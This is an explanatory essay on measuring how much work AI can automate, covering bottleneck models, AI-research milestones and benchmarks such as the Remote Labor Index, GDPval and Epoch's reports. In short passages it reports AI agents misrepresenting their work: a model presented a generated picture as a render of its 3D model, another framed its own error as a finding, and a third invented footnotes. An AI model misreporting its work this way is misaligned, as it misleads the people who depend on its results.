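A similar problem affects quality. If each of the ten steps goes right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, the whole project succeeds 0.95^10 of the time, or about 60%. To get the whole project right 95% of the time, AI would need to succeed on about 99.5% of the steps. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them, so they are pessimistic for work with good checks. Still, an AI that succeeds at 95% of separate tasks can complete far fewer than 95% of whole jobs.

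Economists know this as the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993. The name comes from the rubber seals that leaked in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In many ordinary jobs, too, one badly done task can ruin the whole result. The blogger aleximas gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

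The effect on the whole economy could last for decades. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which 5% of tasks always need a person, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. With σ at 0.3, their formula implies that unlimited automation of the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%. In their simulations, which they label preliminary, the results depend heavily on how fast machines improve. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the existing trend if machines keep improving as they have across US business, but growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry.

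To cause harm, by contrast, an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering could help somebody hack the financial system or a virology lab, even if it could do very little else. The share of tasks it could do would then greatly understate the danger under any of the usual weightings.

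### When people move to the remaining steps

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that people whose work AI takes over can move to the work that remains. Suppose ten people each do one step of a report, at a day per step, so the team finishes one report a day. AI then takes over nine of the steps. If the nine people who did those steps leave, the team still finishes one report a day, because only one person is doing the last step. If they all learn the last step instead, the team finishes ten a day. Moving people lets the team reach the tenfold limit but doesn't remove it.

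The same reply applies to the calculation for cognitive work, which holds the output of the other two-thirds of the economy fixed. If everyone whose work AI took over moved into the remaining tasks, and did them as well as the people already there, the output of those tasks would rise by half. Total output would then rise by nearly 80%, compared with just under 20% if the output of those tasks stayed fixed. Programmers would probably not all make good electricians or nurses, so the real gain would be smaller, but the large difference shows that retraining matters a great deal.

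Shifting a worker's time to the remaining steps can also improve quality. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the others. Suppose a worker gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and an equally accurate AI takes over five of them. If having twice as long for each of the other five raises her accuracy on them to 98%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 60% to 70%.

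Her work on those five steps may now also be worth more, so her pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when the tasks in a job depend on each other, measures of exposure to AI, which simply add up the tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace. This result comes from a model and holds only while there are steps left for people to do. The model also implies that a firm may automate nothing for a long time and then several tasks at once, even though AI has been improving steadily, so flat adoption is weak evidence that progress has stopped.

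The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gain from automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. Suppose AI can do five of ten steps, each step takes a person 15 minutes, and every handover from the person to the AI and back takes 10 minutes. If the five steps are in a row, there is one handover and the person saves 65 minutes. If they alternate with steps only a person can do, there are five handovers and the person saves 25 minutes, even though AI does 50% of the steps in both cases.

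### AI research: adequacy and parity

AI research is the high-impact task that AI forecasters discuss most, because AI that could do it would speed up its own development. The bottleneck argument applies here too. In the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one side argues that if AI gives little help with at least 1% of the work, research can't go more than 100 times faster. That side concedes that superhuman skill at other parts of the work can partly compensate. For example, if an AI chose experiments so well that researchers needed only half as many, a bottleneck in running experiments would shrink by half and the limit would double.

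Because the share of tasks automated is a poor measure of speed, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, defines her milestones by what would happen if people or AI were removed. The table uses invented figures, with progress set at 100 when people and AI work together.

| Milestone | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Removing all the people reduces output by less than 100% for the first time | Progress of 5 without people |
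| Parity | Removing the AI slows progress more than removing all the people, for the first time | 40 without people, 30 without AI |
| Full automation of AI research and development | Firing the leading company's technical staff slows its progress by less than 25% | 80 without the staff |
| Supremacy | Removing the people increases productivity for the first time | 105 without people |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra expects that farms would lose well over 90% of their yield without machinery, and all of it without people. Farming has therefore not reached adequacy. Chess has passed supremacy, since adding a person to a computer's team no longer helps. Cotra calls the 25% in her definition of full automation "pretty arbitrary", and warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition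 can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Adequacy requires AI to do every indispensable task, at least badly. If AI can do 59 of 60 research tasks and the last one is indispensable, removing the people stops progress completely, so AI can do 98% of the tasks without reaching adequacy. AI can reach parity with a share well below 100%, because people may still be better at many important tasks.

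A company could test for adequacy by giving a group of AI agents computing power and a research goal, keeping people out, and checking whether the agents were still making progress months later. The trial would have to be long because Cotra expects that current agents would get stuck within weeks. People could not be allowed to restart the agents or repair their computers, since the trial would then only show that AI can do research with people maintaining it. Cotra doubts that anyone will notice when AI first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to a system that could barely do it. She would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached it.

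Parity is easier to test on a small scale. A company could assign similar projects at random to people with AI, people alone and AI alone, give each group the same computing power, and compare their progress after a few months. In the example, people with AI would score 100, people alone 30 and AI alone 40. If the researchers were out of practice at working without AI, the loss from removing it would look too large at first. The test would also leave out company-wide decisions, such as which model to train next.

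### A task list for AI research

Companies are unlikely to run such trials often, so a task list could be a useful second source of evidence. O\*NET is too coarse for this. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category covers running things, including watching training runs for problems and keeping large computer clusters healthy. The team split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times.

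Epoch AI's researchers also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI assists and a person directs most of the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. The researchers describe their ratings as quite subjective. But their scale defines each number much more clearly than the one Duckworth and colleagues gave their experts, and a milestone could be based on the number of tasks that reach 5.

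That count would still treat every task equally. Suppose 54 of 60 tasks (90%) reach 5, and people do the other six as slowly as before. If those six used to take a tenth of the total time, research can go up to ten times faster, but if they took half, it can go at most twice as fast. Epoch AI suggests surveying researchers about how much AI helps them with each task, and the same survey could ask how long each task takes.

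Time estimates wouldn't solve every problem with the list. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results, if they have other ways to communicate. New tasks may also appear. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and the list would then need a thorough revision before anyone could use it to measure automation.

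## Deciding when the AI has done a task

After choosing a milestone's pool and weighting, its author has to decide which results count as done. Suppose an AI agent (a model that works through a project by itself, using software tools) attempts 100 freelance projects, and experts compare its results with the original professionals' work. Ten of the agent's results are better, 15 are as good, 20 are worse but still acceptable to a client, and 55 are useless. The agent can do 10% of the projects if its results must be better than the professionals', 25% if they must be at least as good, and 45% if they only have to be acceptable to a client.

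The table starts from the middle figure of 25% and changes one rule at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the success bar | Stricter rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Better than the professional: 10% | Acceptable to a client: 45% |
| Reliability | Success on all of three tries: 15% | Success on at least one of three: 35% |
| Cost | Cheaper than the professional: 20% | No limit: 25% |
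| Time | One hour: 15% | One day: 25% |
| Human help | None: 25% | Half an hour of repairs: 40% |

Counting ties as successes can raise a score considerably. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 60% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, if it had to beat the professional and 74% if a tie was enough, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). If AI has to beat the professional, a score of 50% could already mean that it is as good as one. A second freelancer of equal skill who did all the same projects would win only about half of them if the graders never declared a tie.

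The 25% success rate is an average over single tries. The agent gets 15 projects right on all three tries, ten on two and ten on one, which makes 75 successes in 300 tries. Requiring at least one success in three tries is fair when checking is easy, as with code that either passes its tests or doesn't. For a logo, somebody has to look at all three versions and pick one, which is a form of human help. If nobody will check the work, requiring all three tries to succeed is more sensible.

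A cost limit should include failed attempts. If each attempt costs $20 and a quarter succeed, the client pays an average of $80 per finished project, and someone still has to check which attempts succeeded.

In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers reported that clients had asked them to fix or finish work produced by AI. A success criterion that allows no human help would fail all such projects, even if the repair took ten minutes and the client saved most of the price, while one that allows unlimited help would pass projects that the freelancer had almost entirely redone. For freelance projects, the allowed help is easiest to state in minutes.

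The choice of graders also affects the result. A developer has an obvious reason to grade its own model generously. Graders who know which work is the AI's may look harder for faults in it and accept a smaller share. Removing the labels helps only if the AI's style doesn't give it away. A tester could measure the bias against AI work by telling some graders that a professional's work came from an AI and checking whether they reject it more often.

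### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how these choices work in a real test. The team recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and paid them about $41 for each sample of their past work. This produced 550 projects, and the team ended up with 240 after removing unsuitable ones and adding some from other sources. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's deliverable, meaning the finished files that the client receives. The professionals reported their own hours and prices. The averages, 28.9 hours and $633, are far above the medians of 11.5 hours and $200 because a few projects are very large. The team has published ten of the projects and keeps the other 230 private.

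Upwork sorts its work into 64 categories, and the index covers 23 of them. The team left out several kinds of work:

- physical work, such as local photography
- work that needs contact with the client or a team, such as tutoring and project management
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search engines
- work that graders couldn't view in a web browser, such as desktop software
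- most legal work, to protect personal information
- content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of the projects

The last exclusion is odd for a measure of automation because it removes work on the grounds that AI can do it. Mazeika and colleagues reasoned that such projects would provide little information, which is true when the aim is to compare models. But excluding them lowers the share of projects a model can do. A model that does 38 of the 240 projects has a share of 16%. If 40 writing projects were added and it could do 30 of them, its share would be 24%. Excluding projects that need client contact probably raises the share. If 40 of those were added instead and the model could do none of them, its share would be 14%. Brand and Burnham also point out that requiring results to be viewable in a browser tilts the index toward images, video and 3D models,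 and that remote labor includes far more than the index represents.

An agent receives the brief and the files, with an instruction not to ask questions. Three trained graders then compare its deliverable with the professional's on a three-point scale:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
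3. It meets the standard for 2 and is better overall.

The project counts as done if most of the graders choose 2 or 3. The AI's work must therefore be about as good as the professional's, though graders overlook minor flaws if the professional's work has similar ones. The AI must work without human help, but it doesn't have to be cheaper than the professional. Graders judge only one deliverable per project, so the test doesn't measure reliability over repeated tries.

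The graders know which deliverable is the AI's, and their training covers typical faults of AI-made work, such as unreadable text in images. This may make them too strict. But they have only about 20 minutes per project, and took 11.4 on average, to check work that took a professional a day or more. A short inspection is often enough to fail a bad deliverable, because they can stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw. Hidden flaws in a good-looking deliverable are harder to catch, and missing one that should have failed it raises the share of projects the AI is judged to have completed.

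The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly every project. Their agreement rate on projects that at least one of them passed would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex.

The researchers audited every pass, and two of them regraded 50 random deliverables and found none that the graders had wrongly failed. With no errors in 50, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. That rate would matter more here than in most tests because the top score was only 2.5%. If the graders had wrongly failed 5.8% of the deliverables, the true score would have been about 8%. There is no sign that this happened, but the check was too small to rule it out.

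### Four ways to report the result

The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects completed, with every project counted equally. The index also reports dollars earned, which weights projects by pay. In October 2025 the best agent was the commercial product Manus, which completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the same automation rate, 2.1%, but Sonnet earned $1,280 and Grok $858.

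Neither measure gives credit for a near miss. One brief asked for an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The Center for AI Safety judged the 3D model from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of 2026, to be much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone were roughly shaped. The automation rate counts that ring the same as an empty file. In 2025, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted or similarly unusable files, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video of eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A model could fix most of those faults without raising its automation rate much.

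The index therefore has a third measure, Elo, a rating system from chess. Graders compare the work of two AIs on the same project and choose the one that is closer to completing it, or the better one if both succeed. A gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds that the higher-rated side is chosen. The professionals' rating is fixed at 1,000, and in the first results Manus had 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411. This measure is more sensitive, but graders disagree more when using it. They gave the same answer, out of three possible ones, 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

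The fourth measure is how much the client saves by always using the cheapest method that works. If five projects cost $200 each and AI can do one of them for $20, the total falls from $1,000 to $820, a saving of 18%. But the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. A client who tried the AI on all five projects would spend $100 on AI and $800 on professionals, saving only 10%.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

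In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models to the index. The table lists their results alongside earlier ones, with project counts calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Projects done, of 240 | Automation rate | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | Its own product |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.75% | The index's own setup, with more software and time than at first |
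| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% | OpenAI's coding agent, with a desktop and a critic, $50 a project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% | Anthropic's coding agent, with a desktop and a critic, $50 a project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | The same as Opus 4.8, but $150 a project |

According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, only the 230 private projects count toward the scores. But the scores seem to include the ten published projects too. For example, a score of 6.25% is exactly 15 out of 240 projects, but it doesn't match any whole number of projects out of 230. If developers had trained a model on the ten published projects, its score could be at most about four percentage points higher as a result.

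The first figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the team had tested it on only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That means 35 successes, with 22 of the 240 projects untested. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all 22 and 23.8% if it had completed them all. The Decoder gives only the lower figure. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the Center for AI Safety said that the missing projects were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, so a figure near 16% was a reasonable guess. The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes in 240, which would mean that Fable 5 completed three of the 22.

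Both figures are still in use. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% in early July, while the Center for AI Safety was using 15.8% by the end of the month. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still describes current scores as "in the low single-digit percentages". The newest model on the leaderboard is Fable 5, so the index does not yet include scores for the models that developers released later in 2026.

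Scale Labs gives no margin of error for the automation rate, but anyone can work out a rough one from the count. For a share p of n projects, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.158 and n = 240, this comes to 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. On a much larger set of similar projects, Fable 5's share would probably be between 11% and 20%. The margin accounts only for chance in which projects are in the set, not for grading mistakes or the possibility that freelancers sold unusual samples.

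Small differences between models can easily be luck. Opus 4.8 did five more projects than GPT-5.5. Even if it did all of GPT-5.5's projects and five others, chance alone would give all five to one model or the other about once in 16 times, so this is fairly weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better. Luck is an unlikely explanation for Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8, or for the rise from six projects to 38.

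### An automated judge

Human graders need about 137 hours to grade one model, with three graders per project spending 11.4 minutes each. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent that opens both deliverables in the proper programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team calibrated the agent by adjusting its threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the 3.3% that human graders had passed.

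The team then used the judge on two models it hadn't seen before. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables (43 projects), while human graders passed 6.25% (15 projects). For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and human graders passed 8.33%. At least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge passed were therefore failures by the human standard.

According to the Center for AI Safety, an AI judge has to operate professional software as competently as a client would, which is where current agents are weakest. In one project, the brief asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and falsely presented it as a render of its 3D model, which was a crude shape without textures. A grader who opens the 3D file sees this at once, but an AI judge that can't use the program reliably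 has only the picture to assess.

The calibration probably made the judge seem accurate on the older models, because it matched the total number of passes rather than the verdict on each project, and almost all of those models' work was obviously bad. Suppose the judge in effect scores deliverables out of 100 for how finished they look, and a threshold of 80 passes 3% of the older models' work. If a newer model's failures look ten points better, many of them will score above 80, even though a client still couldn't use them.

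The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match), presumably because better-looking work usually is better. It can therefore help a developer choose between two versions, but it can't establish whether AI has reached a milestone. With a threshold of 15% of projects, two models would have met the milestone by the judge's scores, though their true scores were 6% and 8%.

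An automated judge might still reduce the grading people have to do. They could grade everything it passes, but they would also need to check a random sample of what it rejects, because a judge can also miss real successes. For Opus 4.8, that would mean grading the 45 passed projects and perhaps 50 rejected ones, instead of all 240.

### Better models or a better setup

Elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, time and money that testers give a model, changed a great deal between the first tests and the latest. In 2025, most agents had one hour by default and a limit of $30 in model fees, and the average deliverable cost $2.34. Brand and Burnham think these first tests probably understated what the models could do, because the agents had little time and little relevant software on their computers. Some agents also had to use Google's Veo 3 to make videos, so their scores partly reflected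 Veo's weaknesses.

The setup can change a score even when the model stays the same. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it controlled a desktop with mouse and keyboard. The difference between four projects and two could be luck, but it changed GPT-5's place in the ranking.

For the mid-2026 readings, the team ran each model in its developer's own coding agent, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Each project could take up to 24 hours and use a powerful graphics processor if necessary. A second agent, acting as a critic, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back until it approved the work or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more for the same amount of text.

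More than half of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% seems to come from better models. Of the 13.3 percentage points, 7.5 are the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which had the same tools, time and critic. A better setup is unlikely to explain that gap, unless the larger budget made a big difference. The estimate is rough because the gap has a margin of error of about six points.

The other 5.8 points, from Manus to Opus 4.8, combine changes in the model with changes in the setup. The team told Brand and Burnham that it had added software and extended the time limit before testing Opus 4.5, which still completed only 3.75% of the projects, so those changes alone evidently didn't help that model much. The critic may have helped more, but the Center for AI Safety says it improves results without saying by how much. Running an older model in the new setup would help separate the two effects. If Opus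 4.6 scored 7% there, for example, the setup would account for roughly three of the four points between its earlier score and Opus 4.8's.

Shorter reports tend to leave all of this out. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) gives only the two percentages, eight months apart, and a reader would naturally assume that both came from the same test.

A milestone about what AI can do should use the best setup available, because results from a poor setup depend on the testers' skill as well as the model's. It should also limit spending. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average price of a project. The actual cost must have been lower, because the team chose limits that most projects would not reach. Still, at least half of the projects in the index cost $200 or less, so on some of them an AI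 could match the professional's work without being much cheaper.

### A checklist for a reported share

- **Count.** Find the number of successes and the number of tasks, and work out the margin of error if the report doesn't give one. For missing tasks, calculate the share twice, once as if AI had failed them all and once as if it had done them all.
- **Exclusions.** Look for tasks that the testers left out because AI could already do them, and for tasks that they left out because they couldn't test them. The first lower the share and the second usually raise it.
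- **Quality.** Check whether a success means acceptable, as good as a professional or better, and whether ties count.
- **Tries.** Find out whether the share comes from one try, the best of several or success every time. If it is the best of several, check who picked the best.
- **Cost and time.** Divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate, add the cost of checking, and compare the result with the professional's price.
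- **Human help.** Include any help before the work started, such as rewriting an unclear brief.
- **Graders.** Check who pays them, whether they know which result is the AI's, and how long they have. If the grader is an AI, look for human verdicts on the same model, because agreement on older models is not enough.
- **Setup.** Before comparing two readings, check that the tools, budget and time limit were the same. If they weren't, look for one model that the testers ran in both setups.
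- **Date.** Note which model produced the share and when, and look for a newer reading.

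## Comparing results from different task pools

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on two tests of paid work. It completed 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and 30% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. The top score on OpenAI's GDPval was 74%, and Brand and Burnham suspected that Opus 4.6 would score higher. The same model could therefore do almost none of the work or most of it, depending on the test. Newer models have since completed about a sixth of the Remote Labor Index projects, which is still far from parity with experts.

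The Remote Labor Index and GDPval, the two extremes, both test whether the AI's result is at least as good as a professional's, so the success criterion explains little of the gap between them. Most of the gap must come from differences in the task pools and in how much of a real job each test leaves out.

### Tests that supply everything the AI needs

For GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 mainly computer-based occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. One task is to write a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, using a price list in a spreadsheet and safety standards from the web. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

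Experts compare the AI's result with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, won 50% of the comparisons, tied 21% and lost 29%. It was therefore past parity, which means winning as often as losing. It won or tied 71% of the comparisons, but a client might have accepted some of the losing results too, so the share of acceptable results would probably be higher.

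The tasks are cleaner than office work usually is. The AI gets a complete request with only the relevant files, and it never has to ask a colleague what the request means. The pool is frozen, but some tasks have changed because they depend on the live web. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has passed, such as one that asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and these are now easier because a model with web access can look up what happened. Two of the 220 public tasks rely on web pages that no longer load.

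OpenAI has since built a second, internal version with longer workflows from real projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster can't tell from that gain alone whether the share has passed 50%.

The O\*NET study by Mertens and colleagues covers far more occupations. The team asked GPT-4 which O\*NET tasks a language model could speed up by at least 10%, and collected up to two concrete cases for each task it used. The July 2026 version has 12,078 cases of 6,648 tasks. Five of 41 models answered each case, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would judge them:

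| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers at this level or above |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's, without edits | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's, without edits | 27% |

The 60% is an average over all the models, including old ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it understates what the best models of late 2025 could do. The choice of tasks raises the average, because the pool contains only work that a language model seemed likely to help with. It also leads to an odd ranking of occupations, in which installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate (69.0%) and legal work the lowest (49.8%). A repairer's job is mostly physical, but the pool includes only its text-based parts.

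The figures also depend on the version of the study. In the first version, from spring 2026, Mertens and colleagues used about 17,000 ratings of some 3,000 tasks to estimate that the best models succeeded on about 50% of three- to four-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% by the third quarter of 2025. The July version, with over 60,000 ratings, implies roughly 58% and 68% for tasks of that length. A milestone of "20 points above the 2024 level" would mean 70% under the first version and 78% under the July version, so a milestone should name the version as well as the study.

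### Tests that leave some of the mess in

APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI. Investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers devised the 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours on average. The agent has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files. In one task, it must decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European privacy law, using folders that also contain another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. About 90% of the tasks need only a written answer, which an AI model checks against a list of facts.

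The 30% from February 2026 may underestimate what AI can do in these professions. The test's developers used language models to make the tasks harder. If AI can do 50 of 100 ordinary tasks, and the developers rework 30 of those 50 until it fails, its score drops to 20% even though the profession's work hasn't changed. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the setup held the models back. It gave them 79 special tools, many of which only wrap Python functions that the models could probably have used better directly. Scores for models released after the test could instead be too high, because all 480 tasks are public.

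Another way to include the messiness of real work is to test AI on the tester's own job. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Epoch researcher Anson Ho did this with three tasks in February 2026. Claude Code built an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the site's predictions were far from the original model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article and revised it after about forty comments, but Ho would still have preferred to start from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied an article into the newsletter's publishing system but invented the footnotes.

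Ho deliberately chose tasks that would be hard for AI and spent no more than an hour on each attempt, so AI's failure at all three doesn't mean that it could do none of his job. He gave AI a 10% chance of building the website on its first try by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for the copying. He expected the chances to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029.

Epoch AI later expanded his test into the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria the institute would use to judge an employee's work. Staff grade the results by hand, according to Epoch AI's page about the lead researcher, *Kelly Hong*. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the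 rubric items on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in the next round, in November, met the standard for an employee.

The 65% would have been a little higher if the team had kept a task that AI could already do, making a basic chart. Removing such tasks holds the score down however good AI becomes, as self-pollution does in a live market.

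### Rubric scores and completed tasks

Like TurkingBench's average, Epoch's 65% is a score, not a share of tasks completed. Suppose ten tasks have 20 rubric items each. An AI that meets 13 items on every task scores 65% without completing any of them. An AI that meets all the items on six tasks, half of them on a seventh and none on the other three also scores 65%, but completes six tasks.

Epoch's results are close to the first case. Hong and colleagues say the institute would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Even if the rest of the experiment had met most of its rubric, the experiment could still have misled anyone who relied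 on it.

Errors add up over rubric items as they do over the steps of a project, so small gains at high rubric scores can matter more than large gains at low ones. If an AI meets each of 20 items 95% of the time, and the items are independent, it meets all of them on 36% of tasks. At 99% per item, it meets all of them on 82%. The rubric score rises by four points while the share of completed tasks more than doubles, so a milestone should count completed tasks.

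| Measure | Pool | Success bar | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or multimedia | At least as good as the professional's | Three trained people | 15.8% of projects, mid-2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | Correct against a list of facts | An AI model | 30%, February 2026 |
| O\*NET study | 6,648 tasks that a language model could help with | Minimally sufficient without edits | People with experience of the work | 60% of answers from all models; above 70% for the best models on 1.5-hour tasks, late 2025 |
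| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's own work | Every item expected of an employee | Epoch AI's staff | 65% of rubric items, not of tasks, October 2026 |
| GDPval | 1,320 computer-based tasks from 44 occupations | At least as good as the professional's | Experts in the occupation | 74%, early 2026 |

### Are longer tasks harder for AI?

Task length alone does not seem to explain the gap between scores on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. The average Remote Labor Index project takes a professional 29 hours, compared with seven hours for a GDPval task. But APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, at two hours, and its top score was far below GDPval's.

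The best-known measure based on task length is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond that. A time horizon makes sense only if models fail more often as tasks get longer, as they did on METR's original set of 170 tasks from research and software engineering.

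Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and their own:

log-odds of success = a + b × log₁₀(task length)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope b is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times longer. It was −1.08 for METR's tasks and −0.27 for the O\*NET tasks. The table applies both slopes to a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks.

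| Task length | Success with METR's slope | Success with the O\*NET slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 75% | 57% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 43% |
| 100 hours | 10% | 37% |

With the steep slope, models go from failing most tasks of a given length to completing most of them in a short time, and then do the same with the next longest group. The researchers call this a "crashing wave". With the flat slope, progress is a "rising tide", and success rates rise on tasks of every length at once. When the team compared models from 2025 with earlier ones, the newer models were better by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

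Mertens and colleagues looked for reasons their slope was so much flatter than METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, from −1.08 to −0.99. Mistakes in the reported task lengths can flatten a curve, but a typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They favor the explanation that most of METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have definite right answers, while theirs are open-ended.

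The test format may also have affected the results. The researchers gave the models all the information they needed and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. Tasks in computer and mathematical occupations took people about 20 hours on average, and a 700-word answer can hold a plan or a summary but hardly 20 hours' worth of code. The models may therefore have avoided much of what makes long tasks hard, such as working with many files and noticing earlier mistakes. The researchers accept that the survey had to leave out this kind of work, but they argue that the word limit would, if anything, have hurt the models more on long tasks.

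The Remote Labor Index doesn't have this problem, because the AI has to deliver the finished files. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on it were flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need increased. The models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

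This is good but not conclusive evidence against a steep slope. If METR's slope held, a model that completed 16% of projects of one length would complete about 6% of projects ten times as long. With the 240 projects split into five equal groups by length, the margin of error for each group would be about ten points, so chance could hide a drop of that size for a single model. Several models showed the same pattern, which strengthens the result, but less than if they had attempted different projects.

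### Setting a milestone by task length

Task length works best in a milestone about software tasks with definite answers, where the steep slope has the most support. An example is "AI can complete half of a set of programming tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours." The set has to contain enough tasks of that length, and METR's current one does not. The result also shouldn't be applied to other kinds of work. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If the horizon is 100 times shorter, five hours becomes three minutes.

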